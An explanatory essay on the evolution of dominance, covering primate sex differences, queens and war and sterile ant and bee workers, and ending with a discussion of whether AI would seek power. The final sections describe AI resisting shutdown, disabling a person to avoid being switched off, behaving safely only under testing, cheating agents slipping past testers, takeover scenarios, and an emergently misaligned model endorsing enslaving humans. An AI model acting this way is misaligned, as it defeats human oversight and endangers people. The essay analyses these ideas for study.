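*The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average of 47% of contests were between a male and a female in data from 253 populations of 121 primate species. The study tested primatologists' long-held assumptions that males dominate females in most species and that males compete for mates while females compete for food.

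Data on who won contests between males and females were available for 151 populations. Males won more than 90% of contests in 25 populations (17%), and females did in 20 (13%). In the other 106, neither sex won more than 90%. Results also varied within species. Female bonobos won between 48 and 79% of contests, depending on the population, and female patas monkeys won between 0 and 61%.

Huchard and colleagues tested five explanations for this variation and found the most support for two, one of which is reproductive control. If a female can choose when and with whom she mates, a male has to bargain with her, so attacking her is unwise. If males have evolved large bodies and teeth for fighting one another, they can also use them to coerce females. As this explanation predicts, females were strictly dominant in 53% of monogamous cases but in none of the polygynous ones. They were also more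 likely to dominate in species that live in trees, where a female can escape more easily. In species without a sex difference in body or canine size, females typically won 84% of contests with males, but this share fell quickly once males were more than 50% heavier.

The other explanation is that females who compete intensely with one another become better at winning contests in general. Females won an average of 92% of contests with males in species that live in pairs and 82% in solitary species, where females usually don't tolerate other breeding females nearby. In species that live in groups, they won 18%, but they did better where they forcibly evicted other females.

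These two tests overlap. Monogamous primates mostly live in pairs, so the 53% and the 92% largely describe the same animals. Similar body size also supports both explanations. Huchard and colleagues mostly tested one trait at a time and call for analyses that consider several together. Contrary to some predictions, female dominance was not associated with harsh or unpredictable climates, or with coalitions among females.

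The results support the mating account's claim that where males fight over groups of females, they grow large and come to dominate females too. But the results don't show that males want power more than females do. Huchard and colleagues count a win when one animal submits without retaliating and the other doesn't submit. A female may win because a male hopes to mate with her later, even if she has no interest in outranking him. A mother may give way to a male because he could injure her infant, even if she badly wants the fruit they are contesting. Contests between the sexes also reveal little about competition within one sex, since a female chimpanzee can lose to nearly every male and still benefit from outranking other females.

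### Safer ways to compete

The psychologists Anne Campbell, in *Staying Alive* (1999), and Joyce Benenson, in *The development of human female competition* (2013), accept that women compete, but argue that selection favoured less dangerous methods because children depend so heavily on their mothers to survive. A review by Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace, *Who keeps children alive?* (2008), supports that premise. In populations without much modern medicine, children were much more likely to die if their mother died, while losing a father often made little difference.

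Suppose a mother and a father each have four young children and can expect two more. Either could fight for food that would let them raise an average of 0.15 more surviving children, at a 5% risk of being killed. If the mother died, half of her living children would die too, compared with one in ten of the father's if he died.

| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Father fights | 0.15 | 0.05 × (0.4 + 2) = 0.12 |
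| Mother fights | 0.15 | 0.05 × (2 + 2) = 0.20 |
| Mother turns the neighbours against her rival, at a 1% risk of death | 0.15 | 0.01 × (2 + 2) = 0.04 |

The prize is worth the same to both parents, but the argument predicts that only the father will fight for it, while the mother will try to get it by other means. This predicted difference in methods doesn't depend on men wanting the prize more than women do, or on men having more to gain from extra mates.

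Benenson describes how, from early childhood, girls reduce the risk of retaliation. They disguise their competition, exclude rivals from the group and compete openly mainly when their position is secure. They also insist on equality, which discourages any girl from standing out. If she is right, questionnaires may understate women's desire for rank. But the claim is hard to test if open bids for status and an apparent lack of interest in it both count as evidence of competition.

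Campbell's and Benenson's argument requires only that women avoid the most dangerous methods, not that they gossip or exclude people more than men do. It is therefore consistent with the best meta-analysis, which found almost no sex difference in such indirect aggression. It is harder to reconcile with the fact that girls are already less physically aggressive before age two, long before they have children to protect. Selection might have favoured lifelong caution, but then the argument can't be used to predict when the difference should appear.

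Other primates provide some indirect support. Huchard and colleagues found that females dominated males more often in species where mothers leave infants in nests or trees while they feed, instead of carrying them. Females also dominated males more often in species that wean their young quickly, but that association disappeared when the researchers excluded lemurs. The infant-carrying result would fit with contests being riskier or more demanding for a female carrying an infant, although species that leave their infants behind differ from the rest in many other ways.

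Women sometimes compete over mates as well as food or safety. In *Intolerance of Sexy Peers* (2011), Tracy Vaillancourt and Aanchal Sharma had the same young woman interrupt pairs of female students while dressed either plainly or provocatively. The students reacted with much more hostility when she was dressed provocatively. Human fathers can provide a great deal, so women have reason to compete for good husbands even when willing men are easy to find. This makes women a less clean test of the mating account than baboons.

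### Rivalry between co-wives

Women married to the same man share a mate, so any competition between them must be over something else, usually his land, livestock or attention and their children's inheritance. For example, if a man has two wives with three sons each and divides 12 cattle equally among the sons, each son gets two. If one wife persuades him to leave all the cattle to her sons, each of them gets four and may be able to marry much sooner. She has gained descendants by influencing her husband, without gaining a mate.

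Some evidence suggests that competition between co-wives can affect whether their children survive. In *Polygyny as a Risk Factor for Child Mortality among the Dogon* (1997), the anthropologist Beverly Strassmann found that children in polygynous families in a Malian farming community were several times as likely to die as children in monogamous ones. People there sometimes accused co-wives of poisoning one another's children. These accusations don't prove that poisoning occurred, and the higher mortality could have had other causes, such as fathers investing less in each child.

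Polygyny does not always harm children. *No evidence that polygynous marriage is a harmful cultural practice in northern Tanzania* (David Lawson and colleagues, 2015) compared children in 56 villages. Children's health was worse in villages with more polygyny, but within a village, children in polygynous households did no worse than others. Co-wives can also share work and childcare. Rivalry between co-wives is good evidence that women compete for resources even when they aren't competing for access to a mate, but it is little evidence of how strong that motive is in women generally.

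### Did queens fight fewer wars?

Women who compete cautiously as individuals might behave differently when they command an army. In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) studied European monarchs from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. Their main sample covered 193 reigns in 18 states, and about 35 of those reigns (18%) were by queens.

Comparing queens directly with kings could mislead, because the circumstances that brought a woman to the throne might also have affected the risk of war. Dube and Harish therefore used two chance facts about the previous monarch's family. A woman was less likely to inherit the throne if the monarch's firstborn was a boy, and more likely if the monarch had a sister. If these facts affected war only by changing who ruled, they can serve as a natural experiment.

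Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a queen succeeds 10% of rulers with a firstborn son and 30% of other rulers. Suppose also that the successors are at war in 30% of years in the first group and 36% in the second. The 20-point difference in the share of queens then accounts for the 6-point difference in war. Dividing 6 by 0.2 implies that having a queen raises the chance of war in any year by 30 percentage points.

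Dube and Harish found that states went to war more under queens than under kings. In an early draft, they estimated the increase at 27%. The reasons seem to differ between unmarried and married queens. Unmarried queens were more likely to be attacked than unmarried kings, perhaps because rivals thought them weak. Married queens were more likely to attack than married kings. Dube and Harish suggest that queens gave their husbands more of the work of ruling than kings gave their wives, which made an aggressive policy easier to manage.

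The estimated effect of queens could be biased because a monarch's sister could affect war in other ways. Royal sisters often married into foreign courts, and *A Network of Thrones* found that wars became more frequent and longer when the deaths of shared relatives weakened the ties between two ruling families. If sisters' marriages kept the peace, the estimate would be too low. But sisters could also cause wars by producing rival claimants, which would make the estimate too high.

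Statisticians have also warned that the method becomes unreliable when the family accidents barely change who rules. If a firstborn son altered the share of queens by only 2 percentage points, a chance difference of 1 percentage point in war would look like an effect of 50 percentage points. *Inference in clustered IV models with many and weak instruments* (2023) found this problem in supplementary analyses in which Dube and Harish used additional accidents of succession. That finding doesn't directly undermine the main result. *Logit-based alternatives to two-stage least squares* (2023) makes the broader criticism that the standard calculation can count some cases negatively if it adjusts for background differences too simply, so a queen who made war more likely in those cases would lower the estimate.

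Even if the effect is real, it doesn't directly measure ambition. Some of the wars began with attacks on queens, and a husband may have wanted a war more than his wife did. Most of these women also inherited power instead of seeking it. That is partly an advantage, because women who win elections may be unusually competitive. The study is moderate evidence that women with a monarch's power were no more peaceful than men, and weak evidence about how many women would have sought that power. It also fits Campbell's argument, since a queen who declared war usually sent other people to fight it.

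### Less drive or different methods?

Women are probably less violent than men mainly because they pursue rank by different methods, rather than because they want it less. If the cause were a weaker desire for rank, the sex difference should be about equally large for every way of pursuing it. Instead, the difference is small for the desire to lead, larger for physical aggression and very large for killing. Women may still want rank slightly less on average, since nobody has measured that desire well enough to rule this out.

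In other mammals, females benefit from high rank, so selection can favour the drive for it in them directly. If females had inherited the drive merely as a by-product of selection on males competing for mates, the most assertive females might be expected in species where that competition is strongest. Among primates, females in those species win the fewest contests with males, though this is partly because the males are so large. The by-product explanation also does not explain why females are especially intolerant of one another in species where they compete for breeding space. Competition for mates can explain why males so often fight harder and more dangerously, but it is unlikely to be the only source of the desire for rank.

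## Why do sterile insect workers fight over territory?

Female mammals can benefit from high rank without gaining mates, but nearly all of them can mate, unlike many insects. Ants, termites and some bees and wasps live in eusocial colonies, where adults of different generations raise young together and most members never breed. In ants and bees, one or more queens lay the eggs, while female workers forage, nurse the young and fight. If completely sterile workers fight over territory, they can't be doing it to win mates.

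Not all workers are sterile, though. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, classified 546 ant species and found that workers are completely sterile in 42% of them. In another 47%, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and in the remaining 11% they can also produce daughters. A war could help a worker that can reproduce to have offspring of her own, so the best evidence comes from species whose workers are completely sterile.

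### Border wars between Argentine ants

*Cuticular hydrocarbons correlate with queen reproductive status* (Abril, Diaz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Argentine ant workers are completely sterile. Where people have accidentally introduced the species, it forms supercolonies, networks of nests whose ants don't fight one another. The largest stretches more than 6,000 kilometres, from Italy to Portugal. Moffett (2019) reports that a worker moved to a distant part of her supercolony joins the local workforce after a brief inspection at most.

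Ants from different supercolonies attack each other. *When supercolonies collide* (Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues, 2006) reports sharp borders at 16 places where supercolonies met, and intense fighting at the nine places the researchers visited every week for six months. *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006) reports Thomas's estimate that the fighting around one small supercolony near San Diego killed at least 15 million workers in those six months. The total is rough because she based it on dead ants from short stretches of the border. Moffett puts the deaths between two supercolonies at over a million a month.

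Argentine ant workers also control which of their queens breed, although they can't breed themselves. Each spring in the introduced range, they kill up to 90% of the colony's mated queens. Abril and colleagues found that the surviving queens had higher levels of certain chemicals on their bodies, so workers may use these chemicals to choose which queens to kill.

### Nest takeovers by stingless bees

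A colony of the Australian stingless bee *Tetragonula carbonaria* has one queen and up to 10,000 workers. *Multi‐Omic Analysis Reveals Population Differentiation and Signatures of Social Evolution* reports that the workers never reproduce, even if the colony loses its queen.

These bees fight over nests, and thousands can die. Cunningham and colleagues (2014), in *Bees at war*, describe a colony of a related species, *T. hockingsi*, that attacked a *T. carbonaria* hive repeatedly for four months before taking it over and installing a new queen. They also followed more than 260 hives for five years and found that 46 had changed species, probably through takeovers. Lee (2014) reports in *Bees Wage Surprisingly Violent Wars* that only the sterile females fight, and not the males, which do have mates to win.

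Takeovers also happen in the wild, not only in hives that people keep close together. Xia, Keir and colleagues (2025), in *Queen turnover, nest usurpation and colony mortality in wild nests*, monitored 58 wild colonies for five years and detected eight takeovers, all by *T. hockingsi*. They inferred these from DNA and may have missed takeovers within a species. Capturing a nest did not guarantee success, as four of the eight winning colonies had died by the end of the study.

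These colonies reproduce in two ways. Workers either spend months building up supplies at a new site or take over another colony's nest. A takeover gives a young queen from the winning colony a finished nest, food and a brood that will grow into workers. The fighting is therefore part of a competition to reproduce, but the colonies are competing for a place to breed rather than for mates. The young queen mates with only one male. The fighting fits the resource account of the drive for power much better than the mating account.

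### How selection can favour dying for a nest

Sterile workers have no offspring, but a gene that makes them fight to the death can still spread through their sisters who become queens. A young queen can carry the gene without ever fighting and pass it on to daughters who fight.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. His condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is:

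- *rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes.

In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so each male's sperm are genetically identical. If a queen mates with one male, her daughters are related to one another by 0.75 but would be related to their own young by only 0.5, as *Worker reproduction of the invasive yellow crazy ant Anoplolepis gracilipes* explains. Workers are related to their brothers by only 0.25.

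Suppose a colony will produce 100 young queens if it keeps its nest and none if it loses it. A worker who dies defending the nest raises its chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 extra sisters on average. If she stayed out of the fight, she would live to help raise 0.04 extra sisters. Multiplying the young by her relatedness to them puts gains and losses on the same scale:

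| Worker | Gain from fighting | Loss from dying |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 |
| Could expect 0.2 sons if she lived | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.13 |

Sterility makes self-sacrifice easier to evolve because a sterile worker has no offspring of her own to lose. Selection therefore favours fighting in sterile workers but not in workers that could have sons.

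The high relatedness between sisters isn't essential. If the queen had mated with several males and a worker's relatedness to the young queens were only 0.4, the worker's gain would fall to 0.04 and her loss to 0.016, so she should still fight. Heinze (2008) notes in *The demise of the standard ant* that biologists have long known this kind of selection can work without a relatedness of 0.75.

Supercolonies are harder to explain. They have so many queens that a worker may be hardly more related to the young she raises than to any other ant in the supercolony. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* presents the argument that natural selection can't maintain such societies for long. However, workers are more closely related to ants in their own supercolony than to those in rival ones. Thomas and colleagues measured genetic difference on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average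 of 0.08 between nests in the same supercolony and 0.29 between nests in different ones.

The border wars may also be left over from conditions in Argentina, where colonies are much smaller and fight more often. Selection there may have favoured attacking strangers, and the ants may have kept doing it after they reached California, only about a century before Seethaler's report. The deaths near San Diego are therefore good evidence that sterile workers fight over land, but not that fighting on this scale benefits their relatives. The stingless bees are better evidence of a benefit, because the winners gain a nest for their sister.

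### When numbers decide a fight

The larger army doesn't always win. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes battles fought as one-to-one duels from battles in which several members of the larger group attack one enemy together. In duels, the extra fighters have to wait for an opponent, so individual strength can be decisive. Numbers matter much more when fighters can gang up.

The engineer F. W. Lanchester described the second kind of battle with two equations in 1916. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of fighters on each side, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which each fighter kills enemies, then:

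- rate of change of *A* = −*bB*
- rate of change of *B* = −*aA*

When fighters can gang up on opponents, an army's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its members' fighting ability, according to *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*. Suppose 100 large ants fight 200 small ones, and each large ant is three times as deadly. The large ants' strength is 3 × 100² = 30,000 and the small ants' is 200² = 40,000, so the small ants win. If the ants fight in duels instead, strength is ability times number, so the large ants win with a strength of 3 × 100 = 300 against 200.

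*Toxicity and utilization of chemical weapons* found that individual ability can matter a great deal even when a group is outnumbered. In each trial, 12 workers from one of four *Monomorium* ant species faced 20 to 120 Argentine ants. On average, 2% of the *Monomorium* workers died in the most successful species and 97% in the least successful. The number of Argentine ants had no significant effect, though with 24 trials per species the experiment could have missed a modest one. Size may similarly help *T. hockingsi* in its takeovers, since its workers are slightly larger than those of *T. carbonaria* and stingless bees often fight in pairs.

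### How colonies size up their rivals

A colony does better to avoid a battle it would lose, and honeypot ants seem to judge their chances through displays. Bert Hölldobler's *Tournaments and Slavery in a Desert Ant* (1976) describes hundreds of workers from neighbouring colonies meeting on open ground and walking around one another on stiff, stretched legs, usually without injury. When one colony was much stronger, its workers sometimes raided the other's nest, killed or drove off the queen, and carried away the young and the honeypots, which are workers swollen with stored food. Workers in many related species can lay eggs, so this case is less useful for separating territorial aggression from breeding.

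Pavement ants also hold large battles in which few ants die. Thousands of workers gather within about half an hour, and most grapple in pairs for up to 12 hours. Bubak, Yaeger and colleagues (2016), in *Neuromodulation of Nestmate Recognition Decisions by Pavement Ants*, think these battles display the size of each colony. Animal Diversity Web describes pavement ant workers as sterile, but older descriptions may mix several species because biologists separated the common urban species from its close relatives only in 2017 (Moss, Swallow and Greene, 2022, *Always under foot*).

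An ant colony can respond to numbers without any ant counting the enemy. Bubak and colleagues let pavement ants spend 15 minutes with nestmates and then mixed them with an equal number of ants from another colony. About 17% of the ants fought when there was one on each side, compared with 69% when there were ten. The researchers suggest that ants take frequent contact with nestmates as a sign that they have support nearby. Glass beads coated with nestmates' body chemicals had a similar effect, as did feeding lone ants substances that raised brain levels of serotonin or octopamine.

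Sterile workers show that animals can seize and hold resources without any motive to mate. But they don't support the instrumental account, in which an agent seeks power because it foresees that power will help. An ant that fights after meeting scented beads evidently isn't working out what her colony could do with more land. Natural selection, rather than planning, produced this behaviour by favouring colonies whose workers responded to the right cues.

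Colonies can also hold territory with little fighting. *The Organization of Foraging in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta* compares the workers of neighbouring fire ant colonies to expanding gases that press against each other. Few ants enter the strip between two territories, probably because most ants that meet a neighbour there run home, although nobody had tested this explanation.

### Workers that fight for the right to breed

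In these wars, workers fight for their colony and don't gain rank over their nestmates. The wars therefore provide evidence about control of resources but little evidence about personal dominance. Sterile workers have little to gain from outranking one another, but workers that can breed have much more.

In the ant *Harpegnathos saltator*, workers start duelling for the chance to breed when the queen dies, much as meerkats fight for a vacant breeding position. The winners begin to lay eggs and take over the queen's role, according to *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants*. Their median lifespan is about 1,100 days, compared with 217 for ordinary workers. If researchers move a winner into a colony with established breeders, the workers there attack her and she turns back into an ordinary worker.

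Bumblebees separate breeding from mating more completely. Their workers have ovaries but can't mate, as *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* notes, so any eggs they lay are unfertilised and become sons. *The Effect of Group Size on the Interplay between Dominance and Reproduction* describes how aggression breaks out when workers begin competing with the queen to reproduce. A worker who dominates the others can gain sons without mating.

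Bumblebee queens fight one another over nests rather than males, which is stronger evidence against a purely mating-based theory of dominance than any war between sterile workers. Workers share genes with queens, who do mate, so a defender of the theory could reply that the workers' aggression might be a by-product of selection on queens. Competition for mates wouldn't explain the queens' aggression toward one another. Human ancestors, unlike sterile workers, could win both mates and resources, so we can't infer from the insects how much each contributed to human ambition.

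## Would an intelligent machine lack a drive for dominance?

Sterile ants and bees do not compete for mates, but they still fight, because natural selection favoured colonies whose workers fought. An artificial intelligence (AI) system does not compete for mates either, and it has no ancestors that survived by beating rivals. Pinker has argued for more than a decade that such a system need not want to rule anyone. Many of his critics agree that it could lack a desire for power but think it might seek power anyway.

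### Pinker's argument

In his 2015 essay, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goals come from elsewhere, so a machine can be very good at solving problems without wanting anything in particular. For example, a chess program can beat every human without wanting to be world champion. People often want to dominate, but Pinker attributed the worst cases to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate".

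He also found it telling that many forecasters don't consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. In an undated video for Big Think, he gave women as an existing example of an advanced form of intelligence that tends not to want to conquer anyone.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argued more broadly that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection is inherently competitive.

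These explanations don't fit together perfectly. The 2015 version, which involves testosterone and alpha males, resembles the mating account, while the 2019 version is closer to the resource account. Natural selection shaped women as much as men, so if competition of any kind breeds a craving for power, women should have one too. High rank helps many female mammals reproduce, and American women want to lead almost as much as American men do, so women are a poor example of intelligence without ambition. Pinker's argument works without that example, because on either explanation people inherited the craving from ancestors that a machine doesn't have.

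Pinker's other reasons for calm now look weaker. In 2015 he thought human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away and that slow progress would give engineers plenty of time to correct mistakes. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, and notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Faster progress doesn't affect the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, but it leaves engineers less time to find and correct unwanted goals.

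In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), Pinker stood by his claim that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. His latest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander coauthored. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels and then exterminates humanity. That outcome may be very unlikely, but the AI in the story doesn't need an alpha male's psychology to be dangerous. It kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its construction work.

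### Elephants, orangutans and horns

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals evolved an instinct to survive, and their intelligence served it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

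Zador and LeCun draw much of their evidence from comparing the sexes within a species. Male elephants frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, while female Asian elephants have no clear hierarchy. Male orangutans occasionally fight over females, but females don't seek dominance. They conclude that dominance seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

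The comparison is well chosen in that male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so intelligence can't explain why the males fight for rank and the females don't. But two species are a very small sample, and spotted hyenas, whose females gain a great deal from rank, would have given a different impression. The conclusion about testosterone is even weaker, since raising men's testosterone hardly changes their willingness to compete.

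### From possible to likely

Elephants and chess programs show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing did much to spread concern about AI, agrees. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of serving people, counting blades of grass or ruling the world.

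The thesis doesn't make any of those goals more likely than the others. To conclude that a machine probably won't seek power, one also needs to know which goals its makers will give it, whether training will add others by accident, and whether power would help it achieve any of them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in an article for Human Progress that two equally intelligent entities could have completely different aims, or none at all, and might do nothing. An idle machine is possible, but nobody would pay for it. Companies want agents that can finish long, difficult tasks, so the machines that matter here will at least behave as though they have goals.

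### Power as a means

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, describes how an ordinary goal could lead to power seeking. Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. Unless its designers took special care, he argued, it would resist being switched off, try to break into other computers and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this would help it play better chess. Bostrom later listed five means on which he expected instrumental convergence: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own abilities, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

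Bostrom's list of instrumental goals doesn't include rank. Omohundro's chess robot wouldn't enjoy being obeyed or resent an insult. It might use force or threats, but only to get more computers or to keep someone from unplugging it. So Pinker is probably right that a machine wouldn't care about status unless something in its training made it care. But that only partly answers Omohundro and Bostrom, who worry about control.

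In an online debate that followed the *Scientific American* article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and it can prevent this by disabling that person. Disabling them raises its chance of success from 98% to 100%, so the robot will do it, even though it has no hatred, ambition or instinct for survival. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that designers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to build a powerful machine without putting safeguards into its goals.

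Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people have defined instrumental convergence so vaguely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Omohundro's chess robot is a fairly specific example, but an imaginary one. The mathematical versions of the thesis are clearer, and their assumptions are easier to see.

### Three outcomes behind one door

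In Tarsney's example, one option makes one outcome available and the second makes three different outcomes available. An agent whose favourite outcome is chosen at random prefers the second option three times in four.

With 99 outcomes behind the large door, the agent prefers it 99 times in 100. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. Being switched off is like the small door because it leaves the agent with no further choices.

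The result assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training succeeds well enough that 90% of systems most want the outcome behind the small door, such as finishing a report and stopping, only 10% will choose the large door, however many outcomes lie behind it.

Training might also fail. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Wrong goals needn't be random, though. A system that has learned to flatter its users has a wrong goal, but it may have little use for a thousand more computers.

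The answer also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the three outcomes behind the large door differ only in the colour of the walls, an agent that doesn't care about colour has two options. With nothing else known about its goals, the chance that it prefers the large door falls from three in four to one in two.

Finally, the example assumes that the large door costs nothing to open. In practice an agent that tries to gain power may waste effort, or people may catch it and shut it down. Suppose the agent's value for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, and the large door has a cost, *c*, on the same scale. If *n* outcomes lie behind the large door, the chance that the agent chooses it is:

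- (1 − *c*) − (1 − *c*ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (*n* + 1)

| Outcomes behind the large door | No cost | Cost of 0.25 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| 99 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

If choosing the large door lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, the chance that it is still the better choice stays below half, even with millions of outcomes behind it. An agent that people can easily catch and stop would therefore often do better to obey them, even if its goals were random. The argument is much stronger for an agent that could take control with little loss or risk, which fits Tarsney's conclusion that the prediction is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

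The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open. But he found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. That seems a fair reading of the mathematics, which doesn't show what agents with the goals that training produces would do.

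### Can a sensible machine balance its goals?

Pinker's main answer to instrumental convergence is that a machine that pursued one goal at the expense of everything else wouldn't be intelligent. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling such a system "artificially stupid" and unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would invent and put in charge.

Pinker developed the point in the 2019 essay. One of his examples is an AI that floods a town because its only instruction was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thinks such stories are self-refuting because they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but misunderstands a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting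 goals and working out what a speaker meant.

This is a good objection to stories in which the machine misunderstands a request, but a machine could understand perfectly and still not care what the speaker wanted. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a law was supposed to achieve and still look for a way around it. Pinker's own first argument, that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, also implies that a machine smart enough to know what people want need not want to give it to them.

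Pinker could reply that designers supply the goals and the machine's intelligence balances them. The machine's behavior would then depend heavily on how much weight each goal has. Suppose the coffee robot values delivering the coffee at 1, and its designers set a penalty of 0.05 for disabling anyone. If there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off, disabling that person gains it only 0.02, so it doesn't. At a 10% chance, the gain of 0.10 outweighs the penalty, and the robot disables the person. The safeguard works only if the penalty exceeds anything the robot could ever gain by disabling someone, or if disabling people is absolutely prohibited.

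Giving a machine more goals doesn't necessarily make power less attractive to it. An agent with ten goals could use more computing time to pursue all of them. It will hold back from seeking power only if doing so would conflict with another of its goals, such as leaving people able to correct it.

Pinker also trusts ordinary safety engineering. He notes that governments and engineers have used accident statistics to make technology safer, and that death rates in industry, homes and transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. This record is a good reason to expect developers to fix the faults they notice. But unlike a table saw, an AI system that can tell when people are testing it might behave more safely during the tests, which would make its faults harder to find.

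His fallback argument in 2019 was that an AI with a will to power would be helpless without human cooperation, like a brain in a vat, because it would depend on people to build its processors and supply its electricity. That dependence is still a serious obstacle to a takeover. It is less of an obstacle to smaller grabs for power, because people already give AI agents access to the internet and company computers for useful work.

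### Could selection create a drive for power?

Zador and LeCun assume that AI systems don't evolve. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, disputes this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection doesn't require genes or mates. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from the most successful old ones, and companies and armed forces compete to have the best. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish systems that gain influence at people's expense.

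Boudry accepts that selection can act on software but thinks domestication is a better comparison. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs have evolved for thousands of years, and most breeds are friendly because breeders got rid of dogs that attacked people. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to train and release, and their customers mostly want safe, cooperative products. Boudry would like AI systems to have no instinct for self-preservation and never to resist being switched off or reprogrammed.

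He admits that domestication has limits. Dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter because breeders have never completely removed their wild ancestors' instincts. He also warns against a scenario imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army lets robots fight for survival and for control of the factory that makes them. This would recreate the competition that shaped animals, and the robots could come to seek power, as sterile ants do, even with no mates to win.

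A bigger difficulty is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that people "can act only on external and visible characters". A dog that bites is easy to identify, but an AI agent that cheats may look like one that does good work.

Suppose 1% of agents cheat in ways that make them seem more successful, so developers make 1.5 copies of each cheat for every copy of an honest agent. After 12 rounds, most agents are cheats. If testers catch and delete 40% of the cheats in each round, the ratio falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the cheats gradually disappear. If testers catch only 30%, the ratio is 1.05, and the cheats still become the majority after about 95 rounds.

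Whether Hendrycks or Boudry is right therefore depends largely on how often developers catch bad behaviour and whether they are willing to delete a system that is making them money. Boudry's comparison with dog breeding also becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because developers then have less of the control that breeders have over their dogs.

### Learning from human writing

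Unlike Boudry's dogs, which descend from wolves, a machine has no wild past to remove. Today's language models do have something a little like one, because they first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. The text includes politicians' memoirs, quarrels over promotion and decades of stories about robots that rebel against their makers. A model can learn from it how people talk and plan, even though it lacks their mating history.

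If so, the "alpha-male psychology" that Pinker accuses others of projecting onto machines could get into them through their training data. But most human writing isn't about conquest, and developers train models further to be helpful and honest, so it is hard to predict from the training data alone how a finished model will behave.

An unpleasant character can easily reappear in a model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training examples didn't mention power or dominance. Afterwards the model gave hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, the model didn't become hostile, so the flawed code alone was evidently not the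 cause. The model seems to have generalised from the deceit to a broader bad character.

OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity in a model that helped control this effect. The same pattern was strongly active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. This is fairly good evidence that the model was imitating such characters, and much weaker evidence that it wanted to enslave anyone. But imitation can be harmful too, because a system that plays a villain and has access to real computers may act as the villain would.

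### Rank, means or imitation?

An AI system could do the same harmful thing because it wanted rank, because power helped with a task or because it was imitating a character. The best way to tell these causes apart is to see what changes its behaviour. An agent that wanted rank for its own sake would try to outrank others even when that brought it nothing else. An agent that wanted power as a means should stop seeking it when it no longer helped. An imitator's behaviour should change with how closely its situation resembles a familiar story.

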